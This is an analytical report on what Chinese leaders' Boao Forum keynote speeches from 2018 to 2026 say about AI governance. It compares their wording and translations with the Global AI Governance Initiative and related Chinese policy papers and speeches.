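# What Chinese leaders' Boao Forum keynotes say about AI governance

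## The Boao Forum and the keynote speech

The Boao Forum for Asia (the Forum) is a non-profit organisation that holds a conference each spring in Boao, a small town in the southern Chinese island province of Hainan. The main event is a keynote by a senior Chinese leader, which the Chinese government publishes in Chinese and English. These speeches deal mostly with trade, growth and relations among Asian states, and less with technology. Only two of the eight keynotes from 2018 to 2026 name the Global AI Governance Initiative, the principles for governing AI worldwide that President Xi Jinping announced in October 2023. The significance of those two mentions depends partly on the occasion and on how much a speaker other than Xi can say there.

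### Who runs the Forum

Three former national leaders, Fidel Ramos of the Philippines, Bob Hawke of Australia and Morihiro Hosokawa of Japan, proposed the Forum in 1998. It opened on 27 February 2001 and has held its annual conference in Boao since 2002, according to China Daily's *About BFA* (2018). Although the proposal came from abroad, China drove the founding. According to the law firm Mallesons, Hu Jintao, then China's vice president, signalled the country's support at a meeting in Beijing in 1999. Twenty-six countries, nearly all Asian, then set up the Forum in China.

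On paper, the Boao Forum is not a government body. Under the Boao Forum for Asia's *Charter* (2008), which took effect in 2003, its members are individuals, companies and organisations, including two nominees from each founding country, and no more than four of the eleven directors could come from the same country. The charter also binds the Forum to Chinese law and lists government grants among its sources of money. It reserved the vice-chairmanship for a representative of Boao itself, but by 2018 China's chief representative held that post by virtue of the job, according to Caixin Global's *Former Central Bank Head Elected Vice Chairman of Boao Forum* (2018). Zhou Xiaochuan, who had just left the governorship of China's central bank, became vice chairman that year. Li Baodong, a Chinese vice foreign minister, became secretary-general, the official who runs the Forum day to day. The chairman,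 former UN secretary-general Ban Ki-moon, is a foreigner. He won election in the same week as Zhou and still held the post when Singapore's prime minister addressed him in *PM Lawrence Wong at the 2026 Bo'ao Forum for Asia* (Wong, 2026).

The Forum is legally non-governmental, but its management is close to the Chinese state. The keynote is more clearly a government speech, because every speaker since 2018 has welcomed the guests on behalf of the Chinese government.

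Journalists often call the Forum the "Asian Davos", after the Swiss resort where the World Economic Forum meets each winter; Business Standard's *Ban Ki-moon named Boao Forum chair* uses the nickname. Beijing Review (2015) attributes the comparison to the two forums' similar missions and their choice of a small place as a permanent site. Both also draw politicians, executives, and people from universities and think tanks. The state news agency Xinhua reports that more than 1,600 guests from over 60 countries and regions came in 2026 (*China's top legislator calls for staying the course*, 2026). The prime ministers of Singapore, Spain, Malaysia and Côte d'Ivoire and the head of the International Monetary Fund attended in 2023, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Li Qiang Attends the Opening Ceremony of the Boao Forum for Asia* (2023). A leader who speaks at Boao is therefore addressing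 foreign governments and investors at least as much as a Chinese audience, and this shapes much of the speech's content.

### Who gives the keynote

Xi last gave the keynote speech in 2022. It was his sixth at Boao, according to China Daily's *Xi delivers keynote speech at opening of Boao forum* (2022). Lower-ranking colleagues have given the four since then.

| Year | Speaker | State office | Rank in the Party leadership |
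| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | Xi Jinping | President | 1 |
| 2019 | Li Keqiang | Premier | 2 |
| 2020 | No conference, because of the pandemic | | |
| 2021 | Xi Jinping, by video | President | 1 |
| 2022 | Xi Jinping, by video | President | 1 |
| 2023 | Li Qiang | Premier | 2 |
| 2024 | Zhao Leji | Chairman, Standing Committee of the National People's Congress | 3 |
| 2025 | Ding Xuexiang | Vice premier | 6 |
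| 2026 | Zhao Leji | Chairman, Standing Committee of the National People's Congress | 3 |

The last column gives each speaker's place in official lists of the seven-member Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's highest decision-making group. This rank is a better guide to a speaker's standing than the state title. Xi's authority rests on his post as the Party's general secretary and his command of the military; the presidency is largely ceremonial. The premier heads the State Council, China's cabinet, and a vice premier is one of the premier's deputies. Even Ding, the lowest-ranked keynote speaker of these years, sits on the Standing Committee, according to the government website's report of the 2025 speech (gov.cn, 2025).

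Zhao is also a member of that group, as the Hong Kong Government's *CE attends plenary of Boao Forum for Asia Annual Conference 2026* (2026) confirms, but his state office is in the legislature, so he does not direct any ministries. The National People's Congress meets in full once a year, and its Standing Committee passes laws in between. Zhao gave both of the keynotes that name the AI initiative.

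In their speeches, these speakers credit Xi with the policies he announced, call on others to carry them out, and sometimes fill in details. For example, Li (2023), in *Following the Vision of a Community with a Shared Future for Mankind*, listed three of Xi's global initiatives near the start, called them China's proposals for the world, and then told the audience which part of the agenda each one served. Ding (2025), in *Working Together to Meet Global Challenges And Build a Shared Asian Home*, built a whole speech around a keynote that Xi had given at Boao in 2015, and mentioned having been in the audience. None of the three speakers, Li Qiang, Ding and Zhao, launched a named global initiative of their own in these speeches.

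This describes a practice, and a short run of speeches cannot establish a formal rule. But the practice affects how to read a reference to an existing policy. When Zhao names one of Xi's initiatives, he confirms that the leadership still supports it. It would be surprising if he amended it.

A premier has more room on economic matters, which are the cabinet's responsibility. In *Jointly Tackling Challenges for Common Development*, Li Keqiang (2019) opened by citing Xi's Boao speech of the year before, then followed up on Xi's promises with dates and procedures. The government would shorten the lists of sectors closed to foreign investors by the end of June and issue detailed regulations under a new Foreign Investment Law by the end of the year.

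### Market opening in 2018, a security initiative in 2022

Xi made those promises on 10 April 2018, while China and the United States were threatening each other with tariffs. The speech, Xi (2018), in *Openness for greater prosperity, innovation for a better future*, contains four groups of measures:

- Wider market access. China would carry out its plan to raise the limits on foreign ownership in banking, securities and insurance, and would relax the limits for makers of cars, ships and aircraft.
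- A better investment climate. By the end of June the government would revise its "negative list", the list of sectors in which it restricts or bars foreign investment. Foreign companies would get the same treatment as Chinese ones in everything off the list.
- Stronger protection of intellectual property, with a reorganised State Intellectual Property Office and higher costs for offenders.
- More imports. China would lower its car tariffs significantly within the year and hold its first import fair in Shanghai in November. In the same passage Xi asked developed countries to relax their controls on high-tech exports to China.

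Outsiders could check much of this. A foreign carmaker could look up the tariff at the end of the year, and China did cut it that July, to 15 percent for most cars. The following spring, Li Keqiang told the Forum that China had acted to widen market access since Xi's announcement, according to CGTN's *China's Opening Up* (2019). CGTN is a Chinese state broadcaster, so this is the government's own account of how it kept its word. Even so, the 2018 keynote shows that a Boao speech can announce real policy, with named agencies and deadlines that outsiders can hold the government to.

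In the second case, Xi proposed the Global Security Initiative (GSI) by video from Beijing on 21 April 2022. *Rising to Challenges and Building a Bright Future Through Cooperation* (Xi, 2022) sets out the GSI in one long paragraph of six commitments. States should pursue "common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable security"; respect each other's sovereignty and choice of political system; abide by the UN Charter; take every country's security concerns seriously; settle disputes by dialogue; and deal with newer threats as well as traditional ones. The paragraph gives terrorism, climate change, cybersecurity and biosecurity as examples of wider challenges, but not AI.

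Russia had invaded Ukraine two months earlier. Xi did not mention the war, but several of his phrases relate to it. The commitment on security concerns includes the principle of "indivisible security", the idea that no state should make itself safer at another's expense, which Russia had invoked against NATO's enlargement. In the commitment on dialogue, Xi also objected to "unilateral sanctions", at a time when Western governments were imposing sanctions on Russia. For an Asian audience, his attack on "bloc confrontation" would also have brought American alliances to mind.

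Most of the six commitments were old Chinese positions under a new name. Xi attached no budget, timetable or institution to them, so Xinhua's *Xi proposes Global Security Initiative* (2022) contains little more than the list. Later keynote speakers nevertheless kept using the name and called on Asian states to implement the GSI. In 2024 the Forum held a dedicated session on it, where a vice foreign minister gave the speech published as *Implementing the Global Security Initiative to Build a World of Lasting Peace* (Chen, 2024). Chen greeted guests including the heads of two regional security organisations and a former foreign minister of Indonesia.

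The two speeches show the range of what a keynote can offer, from a measure with a date and a responsible agency to a set of principles that Chinese officials then repeat until it becomes part of the diplomatic vocabulary. Both can matter, but the kind of follow-up to look for differs.

### The initiatives and the stock phrases

By 2026 the number of global initiatives had grown to four, and Zhao (2026) credited them all to Xi in one sentence of *Staying the Course and Jointly Creating a Better Future*. The AI initiative is separate from these four and narrower.

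- The Global Development Initiative (GDI) dates from September 2021, when Xi presented it to the UN General Assembly. It is a proposal to put development first in international cooperation and to speed up progress towards the UN's goals for 2030.
- The GSI, from April 2022, applies the six commitments above to international security.
- The Global Civilization Initiative dates from March 2023, two weeks before that year's keynote. It is a call to respect the diversity of cultures and to stop imposing one country's values or political model on another.
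- The Global Governance Initiative is the newest. Xi proposed it on 1 September 2025 in Tianjin, at a meeting of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a Eurasian grouping. It is a plan for reforming international institutions on the basis of sovereign equality, international law and multilateralism.

The "community with a shared future for mankind" ranks above all of them. Xi has used the phrase since 2013 for China's picture of a good international order. Zhao (2024), in *Working Together to Meet Challenges and Create a Better Future for Asia*, explained it as the view that the futures of all nations are "interlocked", so they should stick together and turn the planet into "a big harmonious family". That description is vague, which makes it easy to endorse. The political content is plainer in the 2018 keynote, where Xi tied the idea to respect for each country's chosen social system and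 "core interests", and to "partnership instead of alliance". Beijing's core interests include its claim to Taiwan and the rule of the Communist Party, so a government that endorses the phrase may also be endorsing respect for those interests.

The other recurring phrase is a call for a UN-centred order, which in 2022 took the form of Xi urging countries to safeguard "the international system with the UN at its core" and an order underpinned by international law. The phrase implicitly rejects the "rules-based international order" that the United States and its allies usually speak of. Chinese officials object that a few Western states wrote many of those rules. Xi (2021) made the contrast explicit in *Pulling Together Through Adversity and Toward a Shared Future for All*, where he followed the phrase with a warning against letting "rules set by one or a few countries" bind the rest. Developing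 countries hold a majority in the UN General Assembly, where each state has one vote, and China has a veto in the Security Council. In AI or any other new field, a UN-centred approach favours rules that all UN members negotiate over rules that a smaller group agrees first and others then adopt.

Seven of the eight keynotes refer in some form to a UN-centred system. The 2018 keynote used looser wording, an order "underpinned by the purposes and principles of the UN Charter". In 2019 Li paired the UN-centred system with a "rules-based multilateral trading system", so Chinese leaders do not object to the word "rules" when it applies to the World Trade Organization. In 2024 Zhao urged "true multilateralism" but did not mention the UN. The phrase returned in 2025 and 2026, and because leaders use it so regularly, its absence in one year is weak evidence of a change in policy.

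### Which text to read

The speaker delivers each keynote in Chinese, and the Chinese text is the original. The Foreign Ministry posts an official English translation of the whole speech. In 2024 and 2025 it did so the day after the speech. Xinhua also distributes the full text, which it labels a translation in *Keynote speech by China's top legislator Zhao Leji* (2026), and publishes a much shorter news report. For the 2023 keynote, the ministry also issued a summary.

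The English is close to the Chinese but does not always match it, so an argument that depends on a single word should rely on the Chinese. In the bilingual text of Li's 2019 speech, fixed-asset investment grows steadily "for six consecutive months" in the English but only recovers steadily in the Chinese, which gives no number of months. Official translations of names also vary. The ministry's summary of the 2023 keynote translates its title differently from the full English version, so a search for the exact title used in one will miss the other.

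The news reports are more likely to mislead, because they leave out the passages that matter for AI governance. Xinhua's report of the 2026 speech includes the pledges on market access and the business environment, as well as Zhao's commitment to "innovation-driven development". It omits AI, the four global initiatives and the UN-centred formula, all of which are in the full text. Xinhua's *China calls for solidarity, cooperation to create better future for Asia, world* (2024) also does not mention AI or name any of the initiatives. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs kept three initiatives in its summary of the 2023 speech but dropped the UN-centred formula.

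Zhao raised AI governance at Boao, but neither of Xinhua's two reports mentions it. The omissions suggest that journalists at the state news agency did not consider the AI initiative one of the main points to report to foreign readers.

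## What the keynotes say about AI, 2018 to 2026

The official English texts of the eight keynotes contain the words "artificial intelligence" or "AI" eight times. Five of these mentions concern industry, growth or scientific cooperation, and the other three are in two sentences about governance. Zhao (2024) promised in *Working Together to Meet Challenges and Create a Better Future* that China would help carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative, and he renewed the promise in 2026. No speaker named a specific danger from AI or proposed a rule for it.

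The table gives the counts for each speech. A full name followed by its abbreviation counts once.

| Keynote | Mentions of AI | AI as an economic matter | Global AI Governance Initiative | GDI | UN-centred formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2018, Xi | 0 | No | Did not exist | Did not exist | Looser: an order resting on the UN Charter |
| 2019, Li Keqiang | 0 | No | Did not exist | Did not exist | In part: a UN-centred system, paired with trade rules |
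| 2021, Xi | 1 | Yes, as a field for cooperation | Did not exist | Did not exist | Yes |
| 2022, Xi | 0 | No | Did not exist | 2 | Yes |
| 2023, Li Qiang | 0 | No | Did not exist | 2 | Yes |
| 2024, Zhao | 2 | Only by its place in the speech | 1 | 2 | No |
| 2025, Ding | 3 | Yes, all three times | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 2026, Zhao | 2 | Yes, once | 1 | 1 | Yes |

Searching the 2025 text for "AI" also finds "AIIB" (the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank), which Ding mentioned twice and the table excludes. A search can also miss the UN-centred formula, because the translators keep rewording it. The first half of the formula in Chinese, 以联合国为核心的国际体系 (literally "the international system with the United Nations as its core"), is the same in 2019, 2021, 2023 and 2026, but the English is "UN-centered international system" in 2023 and a system "centered on the U.N." in 2026. The AI counts for those four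 years are the same in the Chinese and English texts.

Counting mentions of AI shows whether a speaker raised it, where in the speech, and how the wording changed from year to year, but not why the speaker chose the wording or how high AI ranks in Chinese policy. Anyone who read only the Boao keynotes would badly underrate the leadership's interest in AI, because Chinese leaders say far more about it at the World AI Conference, held in Shanghai since 2018. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Li Qiang Attends and Addresses the Opening Ceremony* (2024), Xi sent the first conference a letter about AI's effects on the economy and daily life, in the same year that he gave a Boao keynote without mentioning AI. Li Qiang, who also left AI out at Boao, spoke at the Shanghai opening in July 2024, by which time the event doubled as a "High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance". In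 July 2026 Xi himself gave an address there that was wholly about AI governance (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, 2026).

### Technology without AI, 2018 to 2022

The early speeches use a stock phrase about a new round of technological revolution and industrial transformation where a reader might expect a mention of AI. Some version of it appears in six of the eight keynotes, all except those of 2022 and 2026. In 2018 Xi said that this revolution "brings fresh opportunities and presents unprecedented challenges". Every later speaker who used the phrase spoke only of the opportunities or the progress. The phrase presumably covers AI, but it also covers batteries and biotechnology, so it does not count as a mention of AI.

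Li Keqiang's 2019 speech does not mention AI in either the English or the Chinese text. AI would have fit easily into his third recommendation for Asia, which was about innovation. He said Asian countries should draw on their large workforces and markets, upgrade old industries, build up emerging ones and share the results, but he named no technology in that passage. Most of the speech concerns trade, foreign investment, taxes and the state of China's economy.

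AI first came up in 2021. Xi urged countries to develop the digital economy and to "step up exchanges and cooperation" in AI, biomedicine and modern energy, so that people everywhere would benefit from new science. His first appeal was about global governance, part of that year's conference theme, and contained the UN-centred formula. He mentioned AI in the second, on openness and growth. Almost immediately afterwards he criticised attempts to "erect walls" or "decouple", which in April 2021 would have brought to mind American restrictions on Chinese technology companies. Xi was asking for access and joint research, and he identified other countries' barriers as the problem.

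A year later Xi again left out AI, although he briefly mentioned the governance of technology. In his opening remarks he listed "digital governance" among the new issues "vying for attention", alongside the unresolved problem of climate change. This is the earliest reference in these speeches to governing a technology, but Xi did not return to it. His later passage on global governance covered unilateralism, broken supply chains and the UN, and his passage on the GDI covered poverty, food, development finance and industrialisation. The only concrete digital item was a promise to keep working towards membership of the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, a digital-trade pact that Singapore, New Zealand and Chile founded.

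### Li Qiang in March 2023

Li Qiang gave his keynote on 30 March 2023. Xi announced the AI initiative on 18 October that year, at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing, according to China Social Science Network's *Providing a Chinese solution for global AI governance* (2024). The initiative's absence from Li's speech has no significance, because he spoke more than six months before it was announced.

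Li did not talk about AI, although OpenAI had released ChatGPT four months earlier and AI was widely in the news. He came closest in the second of his four proposals, on economic growth, where he called on Asian countries to implement the GDI, seize the opportunities of the technological revolution, and find new sources of growth in the digital and green economies. He said nothing there about risks, rules or institutions, so the passage is weak evidence of an early AI governance policy. The UN-centred formula appears in his third proposal, on global governance. There he also called for closer cooperation on food, energy, the environment, disaster relief, climate change and poverty, but did not include technology.

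Li's passage marks a change in how keynote speakers used the Global Development Initiative (GDI), which Xi had tied in 2022 to more basic needs such as food and poverty reduction.

### One sentence in 2024

Zhao's 2024 speech was the first Boao keynote after the launch of the AI initiative. Zhao discussed AI in one sentence of twenty-six words, in a speech of around 1,500, saying that China would work with all parties to "jointly implement the Global Initiative for AI Governance" for the "sound, secure and orderly development of AI". The speech made five appeals to Asian countries, then four commitments of China's own, to innovative, open, green and shared development. The AI sentence ends the paragraph on innovation. It follows passages on the growth of high-tech investment, China's 400,000 or so high-tech companies, its exports of electric cars, batteries and solar panels, its 5G coverage,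 and, immediately before the AI pledge, scientific cooperation and new sources of growth.

Zhao had more prominent places to mention it. In the first half of the speech, he named the international projects that China had proposed and pursued: the Belt and Road, the GDI, the GSI and the Global Civilization Initiative. He left out the AI initiative, which was then five months old. When he returned to the GDI, he used nearly the same words as Li Qiang the year before about seizing the technological revolution and fostering new drivers of growth, but did not connect any of it to AI. He did not mention the UN either, so he gave no indication of which body should govern AI.

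Xinhua's main report of the speech left out the pledge. Xinhua also issued a three-paragraph item covering only the innovation passage, *China to speed up development of new quality productive forces* (2024), which does include the AI initiative. The agency therefore reported the pledge under technology and growth, where Zhao had placed it in the speech.

### "Secure" or "safe"

The Xinhua item also translates the description of AI's development differently, as "healthy, safe and orderly" rather than the "sound, secure and orderly" of the Foreign Ministry's English version.

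"Sound" and "healthy" are both common translations of 健康 (*jiankang*), and the choice between them matters little. Li Keqiang used the word twice in his 2019 speech, and in the bilingual text the translators wrote "steady and sound development" the first time and "a healthy and growing Chinese economy" the second.

The difference between "secure" and "safe" matters more. The Chinese word behind both is almost certainly 安全 (*anquan*), which is used for national security (*guojia anquan*) as well as food safety (*shipin anquan*). English-speaking specialists usually distinguish AI safety, which means preventing systems from causing harm through error or loss of human control, from AI security, which means protecting the systems from theft and tampering or protecting a country from hostile uses of AI. A Chinese speaker can say *anquan* without specifying which of these they mean.

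The AI initiative uses *anquan* to mean both "security" and "safety" within a few lines. The Chinese text, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *全球人工智能治理倡议* (2023), first calls on states to hold to a "common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable" view of *anquan*, a fixed phrase in Chinese diplomacy that the official translators of the Boao keynotes render with "security". The next paragraph lists four qualities that AI technology should have more of: *anquan*, reliability, controllability and fairness. "Safety" fits better there. A declaration from the 2024 conference in Shanghai lists the same four qualities in the same order, and its English version, Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024), begins the list with "safety".

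Zhao's sentence provides much less evidence. Quoting "secure" to show that China sees AI mainly as a matter of national security relies on a translator's choice, as does quoting "safe" to show that Zhao shared the concerns of AI safety researchers.

### More AI and no AI initiative in 2025

AI was one of the four main themes of the 2025 conference, according to Beijing Review's *Boao Forum discusses how countries and enterprises should approach AI* (2025). Ding mentioned AI three times, more than any other keynote speaker. The first mention was in the third of his four proposals for Asia, on shared prosperity, where he said that Asia was "moving steadily to the forefront of the world" in AI, big data and new energy. The other two were in the second half of the speech, in a passage on how innovation was changing the Chinese economy. He said that Chinese companies had lifted "confidence in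 the market" by unveiling humanoid robots and large AI models. He then predicted that AI would thrive across China along with biomanufacturing, quantum technology and the "low-altitude economy", the Chinese term for businesses built on drones and other low-flying aircraft. The UN-centred formula appears separately, in his first proposal, on mutual trust.

Ding's keynote mentions AI and the GDI closer together than any other. He asked Asian countries to deliver on the GDI and pursue the UN's development goals, and in the next sentence turned to Asia's progress in AI. He then called for sharing technological achievements so that they would support development in all countries. The idea that poorer countries should share in AI's benefits is a recognisable Chinese position, but Ding presented it as a development issue and did not mention governing the technology.

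Ding mentioned AI often but did not name the AI initiative. The omission probably doesn't signal a demotion, because he also did not name the GSI or the Global Civilization Initiative, both of which Zhao had urged Asian countries to implement a year earlier. The GDI was the only one of Xi's global initiatives that he named. A speech built around Xi's 2015 keynote had less room for the newer slogans.

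### The initiative returns in 2026

In 2026 AI was again part of the paragraph on innovation, the second of four about what China would do in the coming years. Zhao began by saying that China had entered the top ten of the world's most innovative economies in 2025, was "leading the world" in AI and quantum technology, and had built the world's largest renewable energy system. He then promised greater self-reliance in science and technology and more "new quality productive forces", the leadership's term for growth driven by advanced technology. He turned to international matters only in the last sentence of the paragraph, where he said that China would "actively participate in global science and technology governance" and implement two initiatives, one on scientific cooperation and the other on AI governance.

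The English version overstates the claim about AI. In the Chinese text, which People's Daily (2026) printed the next day, China's research and use of AI and quantum technology 走在世界前列, or are "in the front ranks of the world", which does not have to mean first. This is closer to the "forefront" of Ding's 2025 speech than to the "leading the world" of the 2026 English, so someone who compared only the English versions might conclude that Beijing had become much bolder. The subject did change, though, from Asia in Ding's speech to China in Zhao's.

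Zhao delivered both sentences on the AI initiative, so a change of speaker cannot explain the differences between them. In 2024 he promised to act jointly with all parties so that AI would develop in a sound, secure and orderly way. In 2026 he spoke only of what China would do. He placed the initiative under the wider heading of science and technology governance, which no earlier keynote speaker had used, and said the aim was for new technology to "better serve people of all countries". He left out the word for safety or security. The omission is weak evidence that the leadership cared less about it, because the clause that replaced it is a stock one. In Chinese, that clause differs by only one character from the one that followed Xi's mention of AI in 2021, though the two English versions look unrelated.

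Zhao did not apply the UN-centred formula to AI in the 2026 speech. Four paragraphs separate it from the AI passage, and he used it in an appeal for fairness and justice that ended with a call to make the global governance system "more just and equitable". Xi connected the formula to AI four months later in Shanghai, in a speech titled "Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI Governance".

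## How the keynotes compare with the policy documents behind them

The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Zhao named in his 2024 and 2026 speeches, is about a thousand words long. It covers military uses of AI, personal data, trade barriers and the role of the UN, but very little of this is in either speech. The keynotes draw more on the concept paper for the Global Development Initiative (GDI), which mentioned AI two years before the AI initiative existed.

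### The text of the AI initiative

Xi announced the initiative in two sentences on 18 October 2023, at a forum on the Belt and Road, China's programme of infrastructure and trade links with other countries. *Building an Open, Inclusive and Interconnected World For Common Development* (Xi, 2023) listed eight steps that China would take. AI came at the end of the fifth, on science and innovation, just after a promise to raise the number of joint laboratories to 100. Xi said China would put forward the initiative and work with other countries towards "sound, orderly and secure AI development".

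A spokesperson for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs gave details the same day in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), describing the initiative as part of China's effort to advance the GDI, the GSI and the Global Civilization Initiative. That makes it subordinate to those three, which may be why Zhao listed them among China's main proposals in 2024 and discussed AI later in the speech.

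On 23 October China's ambassador to the UN, Zhang Jun, sent the initiative's full text to the secretary-general. Zhang (2023), in *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, asked for it to be circulated under five General Assembly agenda items, including sustainable development, information security, cybercrime and the convention banning biological weapons. The UN issued it as document A/78/565. This puts the initiative on record but does not signal UN approval, because the UN circulates such letters at the request of any member state.

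The official English version, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), has three general paragraphs followed by eleven suggestions. Seven points matter most for a comparison with Boao:

- Countries should "put equal emphasis on development and security". The opening refers to "unpredictable risks", but China does not ask anyone to slow down.
- All countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. On this view a country's politics are no reason to deny it the technology.
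- China opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development, and disruption of the supply chain through "unilateral coercive measures". The United States had tightened its controls on exports of AI chips to China the day before Xi's announcement.
- Governments should promote testing and assessment "based on AI risk levels". The text does not define the levels.
- Organisations that develop AI should ensure that it "always remains under human control", and that people can review, monitor and trace it.
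- Developing countries should have a greater voice in AI governance, and should get help to close the gap in AI and in the capacity to govern it.
- China supports discussions "within the United Nations framework" on setting up an international institution to govern AI.

The remaining provisions deal with sovereignty, terrorism, military restraint, privacy, discrimination and ethics. None comes with a deadline or a means of enforcement.

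The text mentions the UN only in the provision on an institution. That provision commits China to supporting talks, but it leaves open whether the UN would run the resulting body and does not use the UN-centred formula. Elsewhere China asks for consensus-based decisions and "full respect for differences in policies and practices among countries", which would let a government resist a rule it disliked. The spokesperson's list of "core components" included the UN discussions and the testing system. It omitted the sentence on human control but kept the word "controllable".

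### What reached Boao

The table shows whether Zhao applied each point to AI in 2024 or 2026, and where he made a similar point about something else.

| Provision of the AI initiative | Applied to AI at Boao? | Nearest general passage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal emphasis on development and security | Partly in 2024, in the phrase "sound, secure and orderly development"; not in 2026 | None |
| Equal rights to develop and use AI | No | 2024: all countries are equal regardless of size |
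| No exclusive groups or supply-chain barriers | No | Both years: against blocs and economic barriers |
| Testing by risk level | No | None |
| Human control | No | None |
| Voice and help for developing countries | No; in 2026 only a wish that new technology serve "people of all countries" | 2026: a "more just and equitable" governance system |
| UN discussions on an institution | No | 2026: the UN-centred formula |

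Neither speech contains a counterpart to the provisions on testing and human control, the two closest to what specialists mean by AI safety. The political provisions have parallels in the speeches because Chinese leaders make the same complaints about trade and alliances as about AI.

The keynotes and the AI initiative also share some wording. Every keynote since 2022 calls for "common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable security", and so does the initiative. The initiative also lists "extensive consultation", "joint contribution" and "shared benefit" as principles for governing AI, and Zhao used all three in the same sentence as the UN-centred formula in 2026. These phrases are older than the initiative, and its drafters used the same stock language as the speechwriters. Their presence in a keynote is therefore no evidence that Zhao was passing on the initiative's content.

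Zhao therefore did not explicitly call for UN-centred AI governance at Boao. In his 2026 speech, he mentioned the AI initiative and the UN-centred formula separately, without explaining that the initiative includes UN discussions on an AI institution. Linking the two is fair to Chinese policy, but Zhao did not make that link for his audience. The 2024 speech does not mention the UN, so any link there comes entirely from the document.

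### Technology in the development and security initiatives

The GDI concept paper mentions AI directly. China circulated it on 21 September 2021, during the week of high-level meetings at the General Assembly (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Global Development Initiative*, 2021), and sent it to the secretary-general with a letter the next day (Zhang, *Letter dated 22 September 2021 from the Permanent Representative of China*, 2021). In the version attached to that letter, the fifth of eight principles is "innovation-driven" development, under which countries should seize the opportunities of a new technological and industrial revolution and cooperate on "big data, 5G and artificial intelligence". The digital economy is one of eight priority areas, with aims that include technology transfer, digital security, better "capacity for digital governance" and closing technological gaps.

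The emphasis is on growth. When Xi launched the GDI, his appeal was to "harness technological achievements to boost productivity" (China Daily, 2021). By 2025 the digital side had grown, at least in name. The concept paper calls its eighth priority "connectivity", which covers infrastructure, rules and supply chains, while the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Progress Report on the Global Development Initiative 2025* (2025) uses the term "digital-era connectivity".

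Li was therefore drawing on an existing text when he linked the GDI to technology at Boao in 2023, and his wording nearly paraphrases its innovation principle. Zhao repeated this in 2024 and added low-carbon development. In 2025 Ding came closest to the paper's detail. He asked for a "development-first policy", which is the paper's first principle, named AI and big data, two of its three technologies, and called for sharing technological achievements, one of its aims for the digital economy.

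None of the three speakers mentioned digital security or digital governance. They drew on the GDI's material on growth and cooperation but left out its limited material on rules.

In 2026 Zhao named the GDI only in a list. He did not mention a separate initiative on using AI for development, which China had proposed at a GDI meeting the previous September. Xinhua's *AI+ International Cooperation Initiative* (2025) gives the text, in which China says that AI has "a vital role" in reaching the UN's 2030 goals.

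China's security initiative has its own passage on AI governance. The foreign ministry published the concept paper on 21 February 2023, according to *China's Global Security Initiative (GSI)* (Baig, 2023), an explainer from a Pakistani research institute. The Chinese government's *The Global Security Initiative Concept Paper* (2023) lists AI as the fifteenth of twenty priorities for cooperation. In that passage, China calls for stronger "international security governance" of AI and other new technologies and refers to its earlier position papers on military AI and AI ethics. It also proposes an international mechanism "with broad participation" and standards based on wide agreement.

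Much of the GSI paper's item on AI reappeared eight months later in the AI initiative, including the phrase about frameworks, norms and standards. The initiative also added a reference to the UN. In the GSI paper, China asks for a central UN role against terrorism and a leading role for the World Health Organization in public health, but the AI item names no organisation.

Li's March 2023 keynote left out China's position on AI governance, which China had published five weeks earlier under the Global Security Initiative (GSI). Li urged Asian countries to implement the GSI, but he used that passage to criticise sanctions, blocs and a new Cold War.

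### Dalian and Shanghai in the summer of 2026

Three months after Zhao's second keynote, Li Qiang spoke to an audience much like Boao's at the World Economic Forum's summer meeting in China, often called the Summer Davos. The meeting opened in the north-eastern port of Dalian on 24 June 2026. Most of his speech, *Address by H.E. Li Qiang* (Li, 2026), is a case for China as a place to invest and innovate. He said that AI had seen "explosive growth" in China and that people around the world had downloaded its large open-source models more than 10 billion times.

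Li then said that the "risks of losing control and ethical lapses are also mounting" and that without governance to match, "the fallout could be severe". He promised that China would work with others to improve rules, make regulation more effective and reduce risks. No Boao keynote has a comparable passage. Li named neither the AI initiative nor the UN, so Dalian would score lower than Boao on a simple count of policy references, even though he told the audience far more about why AI needs governing.

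News reports focused on different parts of Li's speech. Xinhua's *China to continue to participate in global governance on AI* (2026) is a short item solely about the governance passage. The Associated Press story, *Premier says China's tech advancements an 'opportunity' for the world* (Chan, 2026), opens with Li's defence of Chinese technology and his denial that subsidies explain its rise.

Xi's address in Shanghai on 17 July, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), covered several points left out at Boao, including human control and help for developing countries. One of its four main recommendations is about risk. Xi asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control", and near the end of the address he returned to the need to "forestall loss of control". In the same recommendation, he objected to "overstretching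 the national security concept" in AI. He did not name a country, but Beijing usually describes American technology controls this way.

He was more reserved about the UN than one would expect from the Boao formula. He said countries should "recognize the important role of the United Nations" and agree on a global framework soon, but he did not put the UN at the core of that framework or repeat the proposal for UN talks on an institution. He gave more space to WAICO, the new body in Shanghai.

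Xi made specific offers to developing countries. Over five years, China would provide 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars and give 30 countries the use of an AI weather-warning system called MAZU. It would also set up AI application centres with six groupings, including the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. In his 2018 Boao keynote, Xi had also made promises that outsiders could check.

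### Why Boao gets so little

Four explanations for why the speakers say so little about AI governance at Boao are plausible, and all four could be true. None of the speakers has given a reason, so the evidence comes from comparing speeches.

The audience is the most obvious explanation for the difference. Xinhua describes the Forum's stated purpose as regional economic integration and development. In 2025, Ding explained that many listeners "might be interested in where China's economy is heading" and spent the second half of his speech on it. He had followed a similar plan at the World Economic Forum in Switzerland two months earlier. In his prepared address there, *Davos 2025* (Ding, 2025), he treated AI as a source of growth and as a gap between rich and poor countries. He used the UN-centred formula in a separate passage and did not name the AI initiative.

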